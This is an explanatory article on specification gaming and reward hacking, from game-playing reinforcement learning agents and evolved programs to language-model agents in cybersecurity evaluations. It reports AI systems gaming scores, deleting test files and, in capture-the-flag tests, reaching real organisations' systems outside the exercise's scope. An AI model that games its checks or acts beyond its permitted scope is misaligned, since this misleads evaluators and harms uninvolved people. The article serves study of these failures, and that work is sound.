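# Specification gaming: from game-playing agents to AI evaluations that reached real systems

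## Specification gaming, capability evaluations and sandboxes

A teacher who gives marks for correct homework answers wants students to learn, but a student can earn the marks by copying a classmate's answers and learn nothing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article on the site of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses this example to introduce a problem in artificial intelligence. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

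The specification here is whatever defines the task in practice: a reward, a score, a set of rules or written instructions. Many authors call it reward hacking when an agent exploits a reward or score, and they often use that term interchangeably with specification gaming.

### Reward, policy and return

Most of the early examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. A captive dolphin in Mississippi, described in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), can illustrate these terms. The dolphin earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. It began storing litter in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, which earned it more fish.

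The dolphin is the agent, the thing that acts. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets signals from, here the water, the litter and the handler. The reward is the number that comes back after an action, say one fish per piece. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and "tear off a corner and deliver that" is a policy. The return is the total reward over a whole run of actions, usually with a discount on rewards that come later:

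G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a sheet of newspaper can be torn into ten pieces. Delivering it whole gives a return of 1. Delivering it piece by piece gives a return of 10 with no discount (γ = 1), and still about 6.5 with γ = 0.9. Training favours policies with a high return, so it will favour tearing. The handler presumably wanted clean water, but the sum has no term for that.

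Designers have to write a reward in a form that a machine can compute. Rudner and Toner argue that the usual design of learning algorithms forces designers to use a proxy, a simplified and measurable stand-in for what they want, and that good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex. Their example is a robot that should carry a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. "Without breaking anything" is hard to put into a formula, so a designer might instead encourage the robot to keep a certain distance from other objects, and penalize it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Distance is easy to measure, and a robot that keeps its distance usually doesn't break things.

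A proxy can fail because of a very small omission. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers gave it a fixed bonus for raising the bottom face of the red block above about 3 centimetres. The agent flipped the red block over, which earned the same bonus as stacking it and was much easier. Krakovna and colleagues note that ruling this out would also require specifying that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block, conditions that look obvious once one has seen the flip. The best-known case of the same kind is a boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished its race.

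Better algorithms do not fix specification gaming and can make it worse. A weak learner may never find an odd solution that a strong one does, so a slightly wrong reward can look fine for years and then fail when the learner improves. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the task specification. They point out that the loophole doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximises a given score.

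Designers can also have people judge the results and train the agent to predict and earn their approval. Rudner and Toner mention a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to define by formula, from hundreds of human comparisons between pairs of video clips. With this method, what the judges think they see stands in for the designers' goal. In another experiment, an agent meant to grasp an object learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

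In a laboratory, researchers can sometimes directly measure the gap between an agent's reward and its designers' intent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small artificial environments for testing safety problems. Each environment has a reward, which the agent learns from, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures whether it behaved as the designers intended. An agent with a high reward and a low performance score has gamed its specification. This method is rarely available outside toy environments, because designers who could write down the performance function would normally have used it as the reward.

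### Krakovna's list

By early 2018, the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Joel Lehman, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, among others, had independently collected examples of specification gaming. That April, Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the 2020 article, merged their collections into one spreadsheet with a common format. She announced it on her personal blog and added a form for anyone to submit more examples.

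The list started with 30 entries and had around 60 by April 2020. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) puts it at over 70, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) at around 70, so it grew quickly for two years and slowly after that. The list takes submissions and may well have grown since the last of those counts, in April 2024.

Krakovna's list includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor or surprising. By that standard, a dolphin that shredded litter to earn extra fish would be hacking, but one that brought in very little litter would just be bad at its job. The rule is sensible, but applying it takes judgement. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, it also pursued its objective in a way experts had not expected, and people admired it. The flipped block and Move 37 differ in whether the designer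 is pleased with the result. Krakovna and colleagues place them on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell the two ends apart.

The list shows that agents have gamed specifications in dozens of different ways, but it cannot show how often an ordinary training run goes wrong, because nobody submits the runs that went well. Krakovna valued the variety for its use in argument. People who see one example tend to answer that the designer should simply have closed that loophole, and that answer is harder to defend when there are fifty examples.

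The entries also come mostly from low-stakes settings. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* notes that most clear examples arose in toy environments, but adds that some deployed systems had already done harm through specification gaming. Social media feeds are the usual example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a company tells its system to maximise the time users spend on the site, and the system learns that controversial and emotionally charged posts keep people scrolling longer than balanced ones.

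### Capability evaluations and capture-the-flag exercises

The more recent cases involve language models that work as agents, running commands, writing programs and using online services over many steps with little or no human direction between them. An agent's specification is usually a written prompt and a scorer, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent has completed the task. In an ordinary test, the testers receive the score but do not use it to train the model further. If the agent still tries to get a high score, that behavior must come from earlier training or from the wording of the task.

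A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it will do for a normal customer. Developers run these tests before release to learn which safeguards a model needs. Skill at breaking into computers is one of the abilities they measure most closely, because both defenders and criminals can use it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

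Capture-the-flag exercises test both human security specialists and AI models. In the version for models, the agent reads a fictional scenario and learns that a secret string, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The agent must break into that machine and retrieve the flag. The instructions don't prescribe a method, because finding one is the skill being tested. The scorer can then compare the agent's string with the correct one, which is a quick and unambiguous check.

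A flag is itself a stand-in for the ability to find and exploit a weakness. Testers accept the string as proof of that ability because they assume there is no other way to get it, but an agent that comes across an answer key has the same string. Unless the scorer also examines how the agent got it, the exercise has the same weakness as the homework, since it gives credit for the answer however it was obtained.

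Testers commonly run these exercises with some of a model's usual safeguards switched off. A released model is typically trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. The company may also monitor use. If a classifier stops an attack halfway, the testers can't tell whether the model could have finished it. OpenAI (2026) said that it leaves its production classifiers out of one such test to estimate the "maximal cyber capabilities" of its models.

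Testers vary in how many safeguards they remove. OpenAI ran that test on models that were also less inclined than usual to refuse cyber tasks. Anthropic reported that the models in the evaluations it reviewed lacked the classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, and that on other occasions it tests "helpful-only" versions without that training. When an agent goes too far with its safety training intact, the incident is stronger evidence about the model that customers will get. In either case, the testers have removed protections that would otherwise help keep the agent out of other people's computers. Anthropic states that this sort of testing is safe only if something else contains the agent.

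### Sandboxes and scope

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. When a model edits a presentation or runs code, for example, the action takes place on the virtual computer. The sandbox restricts which code can run and whether it can affect anything outside, and for some tasks it has no internet connection.

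Few useful sandboxes are completely sealed. Agents that write software need to install other people's software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages through an internal service that had internet access for that limited purpose. Each such opening makes containment depend on another piece of software being secure. People also misconfigure tests by leaving open a connection they thought was closed or by assigning a task that has no solution, and the agent may find the mistake before the testers do.

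Scope, the set of systems and actions that a task permits, is a different sort of limit. A company that hires specialists to attack its network normally agrees with them in writing on which machines they may touch, and an honest specialist who finds an unsecured machine outside the agreed list leaves it alone. Testers have often not specified scope in exercises for models. If every machine in the sandbox is fictional, the agent can attack whatever it finds, and a list seems unnecessary. The prompts in the Anthropic cases told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

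The sandbox limits which systems an agent can reach, while the scope defines which systems and actions the task permits. The scope can safely go unwritten only if the agent can't reach anything outside it. Once the agent can reach a machine outside the exercise, the lack of a list of permitted targets becomes a fault in the specification, like the missing condition on the Lego block, and the agent has to work out the limit itself. This may be difficult because testers deliberately make these exercises realistic, so the fact that a target looks like a real company does not prove that it is one. An action is out of scope if the task did not permit that kind of action or did not permit acting on that system, whether or not anyone told the agent. This definition deliberately leaves out blame, so it covers both an agent that knew it was trespassing and one whose testers had misinformed it.

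Krakovna and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2020. They imagined an agent managing road traffic whose designers had assumed, perhaps without thinking about it, that the routing system had no security holes. A clever enough agent might find one and use it. They also observed that designers usually assume an agent's actions cannot affect its task specification, which is true in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world.

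Between April and July 2026 the assumption failed in several places. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing; Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises; and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 out-of-scope cases in 10 of 122 test runs. The boat that circled for points lost a race in a video game. These agents were also pursuing a score or a flag, but the loopholes they used led into real systems, and some of the people and companies they acted against had never agreed to take part in a test and did not know that one was under way.

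## A boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most players aim to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress. In 2016 OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on the game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, the company had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

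The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, so anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

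Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, retold the story in a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He recalled Amodei's reaction at the time: "I love this boat", because "It explains the safety problem". In this retelling, the boat sets itself on fire in order to reach its target again. The 2016 post probably describes the fires better, listing them among the things that happened despite the high score. Catching fire presumably lost the agent few points, so training did little to remove the behavior.

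Clark also sees no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a reward that only correlates with being helpful. In both cases the designers train on a proxy. The boat's proxy is simple enough to work through on paper.

### Why circling beat finishing

OpenAI's post gives no point values, so all the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose one circuit of the lagoon takes k steps and earns r points. The boat could instead reach the finish after T steps, collect a bonus F and end the episode. Discounted by γ per step, circling for ever is worth

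L = rγᵏ + rγ²ᵏ + rγ³ᵏ + …

After one circuit the boat is back where it started, with the same endless series ahead of it, so L = γᵏ(r + L). Solving for L gives

L = rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

while finishing is worth Fγᵀ. (The earlier formula for the return discounts everything by one step less, which would change both values by the same factor.)

If r = 10, k = 20 and γ = 0.99, then γ²⁰ is about 0.82 and the loop is worth about 45. A bonus of F = 100 that takes T = 100 steps to reach is worth about 37, because γ¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Circling is therefore the best policy under this reward, and an algorithm that learns to circle is working correctly.

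A designer could make finishing the better choice by raising the bonus above about 123 or by shortening the route to the finish to 79 steps or fewer. With these values of r, k, F and T, no value of γ makes finishing the better choice. At γ = 0.999 the loop is worth about 495 and the finish about 90, and at γ = 0.95 they are worth about 5.6 and 0.6.

The calculation understates the value of heading for the finish because it leaves out points for targets the boat hits on the way. If the course gave as many points as the lagoon, 10 every 20 steps, the two policies would be level until step 100. The 100 points for finishing would then be worth more than the 45 from continuing to circle. Circling is better only if the lagoon gives more points than the course or if finishing gives few points, and OpenAI's post mentions no points for finishing.

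*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reported a similar balance in small language models. Models that had switched from cheating to solving problems properly went back to cheating when proper solutions earned too little reward. The researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each training step to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10, and the models returned to cheating sooner under lower limits. When the researchers made the problems easier, so that proper solutions earned reward more often, one of the two models never went back to cheating.

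An agent can also get stuck in a loop that is not its best policy. In a toy boat race that Leike and colleagues built in 2017, one of their gridworlds, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into a text version of the race and told them only what the grid looked like and which moves they could make. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile, and kept doing so after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more of the visible reward, 24 against 9. GPT-5-mini's loop was therefore a poor way to earn even the visible reward, so it hardly counts as a hack by the standard of Krakovna's list.

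Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are closer to the original case. They trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden performance score. Afterwards, they moved back and forth on one tile. In the two largest, the visible reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with nearly 50 for completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, because a model that can read the grid finds a rewarding move at once, training reinforces that move, and the model never tries a full lap.

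### The bicycle agent and potential-based shaping

OpenAI took its lagoon from a game that others had designed, but in an older case researchers created the loop themselves while trying to help the agent. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article, Randløv (1998) described an agent that could turn the handlebars and lean, and was punished only when the bicycle fell over. It needed about 500 falls to learn to balance.

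An agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal, but they did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

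Researchers call such extra rewards shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple actions.

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a short row of positions. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal makes a forward step worth +2, while a backward step still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever will eventually earn more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. If each backward step also loses an extra 3 points, the round trip totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus or penalty.

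Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might for instance rise as the bicycle nears the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. They proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged. They also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form of change is safe in every environment, and they traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

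The proof rests on cancellation. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Over a long run, the term with γ raised to a high power shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

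A loop begins and ends in the same state, so without discounting, the shaping rewards along it sum to zero. With discounting, a single circuit can leave a small remainder, but over an endless run the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀), the same as for any other policy. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to the height of a landscape. The agent earns reward for climbing and loses it for descending, so a walk that returns to its starting point gains no height overall.

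Wiewiora also proved that, for several common learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the learner's initial estimate of each state's value. Later experience can therefore correct a bad potential, which may slow learning but cannot make the wrong policy optimal. If an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) has no time to fade away, so the potential of every final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Designers can easily miss this condition.

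Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) present CoastRunners as a case of reward shaping without a potential. On their account, the targets gave extra rewards on the way to finishing, and those rewards made circling the best policy. This suggests a repair that keeps the finishing bonus, drops the points for targets, and rewards progress through a potential of −50 at the start and 0 at the finish. With the invented numbers used above, finishing is worth 37 before shaping and circling is worth 0. Shaping adds 50 to both, so finishing is worth 87 and circling 50.

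In the original post, however, the targets produced the game's score, which OpenAI had treated as a measure of racing, so there was no correct underlying reward for the theorem to preserve. Adding the same potential to the points for targets would have raised circling from 45 to 95 and finishing from 37 to 87, leaving circling ahead. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the best, even if nobody wanted it, so the designer has to change the underlying reward to get rid of the circling.

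OpenAI therefore proposed changing where the reward comes from. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish. People could also judge its runs, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Or the agent could infer from many other racing games that finishing is what usually matters. They worried that an agent using this last approach might learn from games with a small penalty for leaving the road, then wrongly conclude that the penalty is also small where the stakes are higher.

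Designers of language-model agents face the same problem. *HarnessMDP* (2026) includes a proof that rewarding an agent directly for checking or revising its work can favour unnecessary steps, and its experiments reward only the quality of the final result. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs. A bonus that the agent can collect only once doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which runs earn the most reward.

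### Sudden drops in true reward as agents grow more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's strength affects its use of loopholes like the lagoon in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different strength on each proxy and measured them against a separate true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In some tests they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

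In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars that are trying to join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward was for a short average commute, and the proxy was for a high average speed, which sounds similar. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars before the motorway and never merged. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered the stopped cars and no longer had to brake.

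Larger networks lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly at some threshold, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, and they concluded that extrapolating from weaker agents is not enough to predict them. Checking whether the proxy usually agrees with the true reward would not have been enough either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases they examined and the agents still exploited the difference.

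Some of the drops in true reward depend on how the researchers defined it. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks did more to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, as the proxy required, but they used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, though a patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the result. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but reduced the true reward because early restrictions are politically damaging. The traffic example is more convincing, since drivers don't want to wait indefinitely on a slip road.

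Pan and colleagues also tried to catch such failures without access to the true reward, by comparing a new agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. The detectors they tried were unreliable. One scored 89 percent on a traffic task and 45 percent on the COVID-19 task, on a scale where 50 percent is no better than guessing and 100 percent is perfect.

Prediction has improved since then, at least for one kind of task. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems. The onset of hacking depended on the model's initial tendency to hack, the training recipe and chance. A simulator predicted the onset with a median error of 11.3 percent without carrying out the training run, and it also worked for unseen changes in model size. Separately, researchers in 2026 directly measured whether more capable language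 models cheat more often.

Greater capability did not always lead to worse results in the 2022 experiments. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints, so the flawed proxy did no harm. Some agents, however, survived by exploiting a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

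## Agents that exploited faults in games and simulated physics

CoastRunners worked as its makers intended, but OpenAI mistook its score for a measure of how well an agent raced. In other cases the score may be a fair measure, but the game or simulator that produces it has a fault. Many known examples come from evolutionary methods, which repeatedly keep the best-scoring candidates from a batch and vary them at random.

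### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, a 1980s arcade game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and must change the colour of every cube by landing on it, while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s to train agents on an Atari version of Q\*bert and seven other Atari games.

The agent's policy is a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which turns the picture on the screen into a joystick movement. In each round the program makes 798 copies of the network, adds different random noise to each, and lets each copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the network towards the best 50:

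θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ stands for the 1.7 million numbers, ε₁ is the noise in the best copy, ε₂ is the noise in the second best, and σ sets the size of the noise. The weights w fall from about 8 percent for the best copy to almost nothing for the fiftieth. The formula does not depend on how a copy got its points. If a few copies score highest by triggering a bug, the next network moves towards whatever they did.

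Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran this three times per game, each time for ten hours on 400 processors. In one Q\*bert solution, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for the kill are enough to earn another, so it can keep repeating the cycle. The researchers had let each episode continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies like this one, which span several lives.

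*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says instead that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. If the original paper is right, the agent needed no programming error and simply found a loop that earned points under the scoring rules, as the boat did in the lagoon. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both accounts, and the second came a month later, so it may be a correction.

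The other solution is clearly a bug. The agent completes the first level and then hops about, seemingly at random. The game does not move on to the second level, but the cubes start to blink and the agent gains close to a million points before the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000, and add that the game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

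The agent could not do this reliably. When the researchers tested the same network 30 times, varying the start of the game slightly, it scored low in 22 games. Its average score was 263,242, about what eight scores near a million and 22 low scores would produce. No single game scored close to that average. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that it "certainly doesn't look right", but he doubted the arcade version would do the same. The fault was probably in the Atari port, whose code he didn't know.

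### Box surfing and free energy

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned by reinforcement learning instead of evolution. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. At each step after that, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite score. The agents got no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

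As the two sides trained against each other, six strategies appeared in turn. The timings below are from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which is from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Games of training, roughly | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away, seekers chase | from the start | Ordinary movement |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | 25 million | Boxes that agents can move and lock |
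| Seekers climb in over ramps | 100 million | Movable ramps |
| Hiders lock the ramps far from the fort | 110 million | Locks that the other team can't undo |
| Seekers "surf" to the fort on top of a box | 380 million | A movement rule that works off the ground |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million | The same locks |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after agents learned to lock the ramps. Box surfing was possible because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the environment allowed this even when they were off the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it and push itself along, moving the box with it. This was the only one of the six strategies that depended on a fault, which was in OpenAI's movement rule rather than in the physics engine's calculations.

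Other tricks, outside the six, did abuse the physics engine. The technology site Packt Hub reported that hiders exploited the physics of contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Baker and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty of 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square, ten times what a hider could earn in a step.

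Usually the designer has to fix a fault, but here the opposing team, the hiders, partly blocked the exploit by locking the boxes. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box.

Simulated creatures had exploited faults in simulated physics long before this. Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims, in work published in 1994, evolved creatures made of connected blocks and rewarded them for swimming. Some learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Sims's simulator used the Euler method, which advances time in short jumps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each jump.

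A weight on a spring shows why twitching paid. If the weight swings with frequency ω and the simulator takes jumps of length h, then each jump multiplies the weight's energy by

1 + ω²h²

when the true factor is exactly 1. With h = 0.01 seconds and a slow swing of ω = 1, the energy grows by about 1 percent over a simulated second. With ω = 20, roughly three swings a second, it grows about fiftyfold. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the same kind of error would reward fast movement in small parts, and a swimmer can turn the extra energy into speed.

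In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a control program for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The program had to slow the aircraft smoothly, and it scored better the less force it put on the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a hard problem, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied a force that would have torn a real aircraft apart. The number was too large for the simulator to store, so it sometimes rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score.

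### Crashed opponents, deleted answers and a paused game

The fault can also be in software that the designer doesn't think of as part of the task. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinite board. One student evolved a neural network that could output moves with very large coordinates. According to Lehman and colleagues, the network began choosing extremely distant squares and won many games this way. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

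The move was legal because the board had no edge. The network had no information about its opponents' memory. It didn't need any, because networks that produced distant moves won more often and the evolutionary method kept them.

GenProg, a program-repair system, evolves changes to a faulty program and favours versions that do better on a set of tests. In one set of experiments, the tests compared each version's output with a correct output stored in a text file. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One version had deleted the files, and without them the tests gave every version full marks. Of the cases in this section, this one most resembles language models' later tampering with a chess match, because the program changed the materials used to test it.

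The Tetris player that paused needed no fault in the game. Murphy (2013) wanted a program that could play Nintendo games without being told the rules. He published the work as *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* at a joke conference on 1 April, with a note that it was real.

The first part of Murphy's method analyzes a recording of a person playing and looks for locations in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where the values tend to go up, on the theory that winning means some value is rising. Sometimes it has to combine values. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the level number drops from 4 to 1 when the player enters a new world, so progress looks steady only if the world is compared before the level, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. The second part tries many sequences of button presses on a simulated console, keeps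 those that raise the values most, and rewinds to try again.

The program played Tetris very badly. Placing a piece earns a few points immediately, so it piled pieces up as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

The fault was in the objective that Murphy's first program had worked out, not in Tetris, which paused as it should. Discussing the same behavior in another game, Murphy suggests that pausing probably registers as modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, keep advancing. The search also looked a short way ahead, to the point where the game would end, and nothing in the objective favored a finished game over a paused one.

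In *Bubble Bobble*, pausing helped the program play well. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames while it searched at random for a promising sequence of moves, then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters.

### Why search finds faults that people miss

People who test a game have an idea of how it is supposed to work, so they have little reason to jump around on a finished level or place a tic-tac-toe piece a billion squares away. A search method is not guided by such expectations unless its designer builds them in. It also makes far more attempts than human testers do. At one minute per game, a person would need more than 700 years of continuous play to complete the 380 million games of hide-and-seek that agents played before box surfing appeared.

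An agent learns to exploit a fault in the same way that it learns anything else. Some variation in its behaviour happens to trigger the fault, the score goes up, and the learning method makes that behaviour more likely. The method never checks the behaviour against a manual or the rules the designer intended, so the agent learns only from the program as it runs, including its mistakes. For example, if an aircraft simulator counts huge forces as zero, braking hard enough is harmless in that simulator.

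Fixing one fault often uncovers another. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at a single point, which the physicists' energy model had not ruled out. They corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

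Blocking even one kind of behaviour can take several attempts. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when given the test's fixed inputs, so they passed. Certain tasks sped up their copying, and when he made the inputs resemble normal conditions, the organisms evolved to do those tasks only some of the time, so some still passed. He finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates in the main population and removing the fast-reproducing organisms there.

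### Clever moves and exploits

Lehman and colleagues count many such results as creative, using a standard definition that requires something to be both original and effective. The Q\*bert bug meets it because it was new and very effective at scoring points. Feldt's overflow also meets it if effectiveness means a high score, but not if it means landing an aircraft. The definition therefore can't distinguish a clever move from an exploit until someone has said what the result is for.

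One practical check is whether a solution would still work outside the simulator, which the overflow would not. Lehman and colleagues class a six-legged robot's way of walking as a legitimate surprise. The researchers had asked for the fastest way to walk with every possible amount of contact between feet and ground, and assumed the robot couldn't walk without any contact. In simulation, it flipped over and walked on its elbows, which might be useful for a real robot with damaged feet.

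The check is less clear for a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit worked perfectly and had no simulator faults to exploit, but it depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on quirks of that particular chip. It counts as a success if Thompson needed one working chip, but not if he needed a design to copy.

Whether a behaviour counts as a clever solution or an exploit can also depend on the researchers' purpose. In a variant of hide-and-seek, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and Bowen Baker and colleagues hoped that they would build large forts around it. The hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner while they were frozen at the start of the game and walled them in with boxes. The researchers were delighted, because they were studying how complex behaviour arises from competition. Someone designing a fair game would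 have called it a loophole and let the seekers move. Baker was also pleased with box surfing and told Quanta Magazine that "it was exciting when it did" happen. Krakovna and her colleagues found no objective line between Move 37 and the flipped block, and they would have the same difficulty here.

Even unwanted exploits can be useful. Lehman and colleagues call many of them unintended debugging because they reveal errors that would otherwise stay in the software. Feldt's landing experiment led him to propose using evolution to test programs, and his papers were among the early works in what is now called search-based software engineering.

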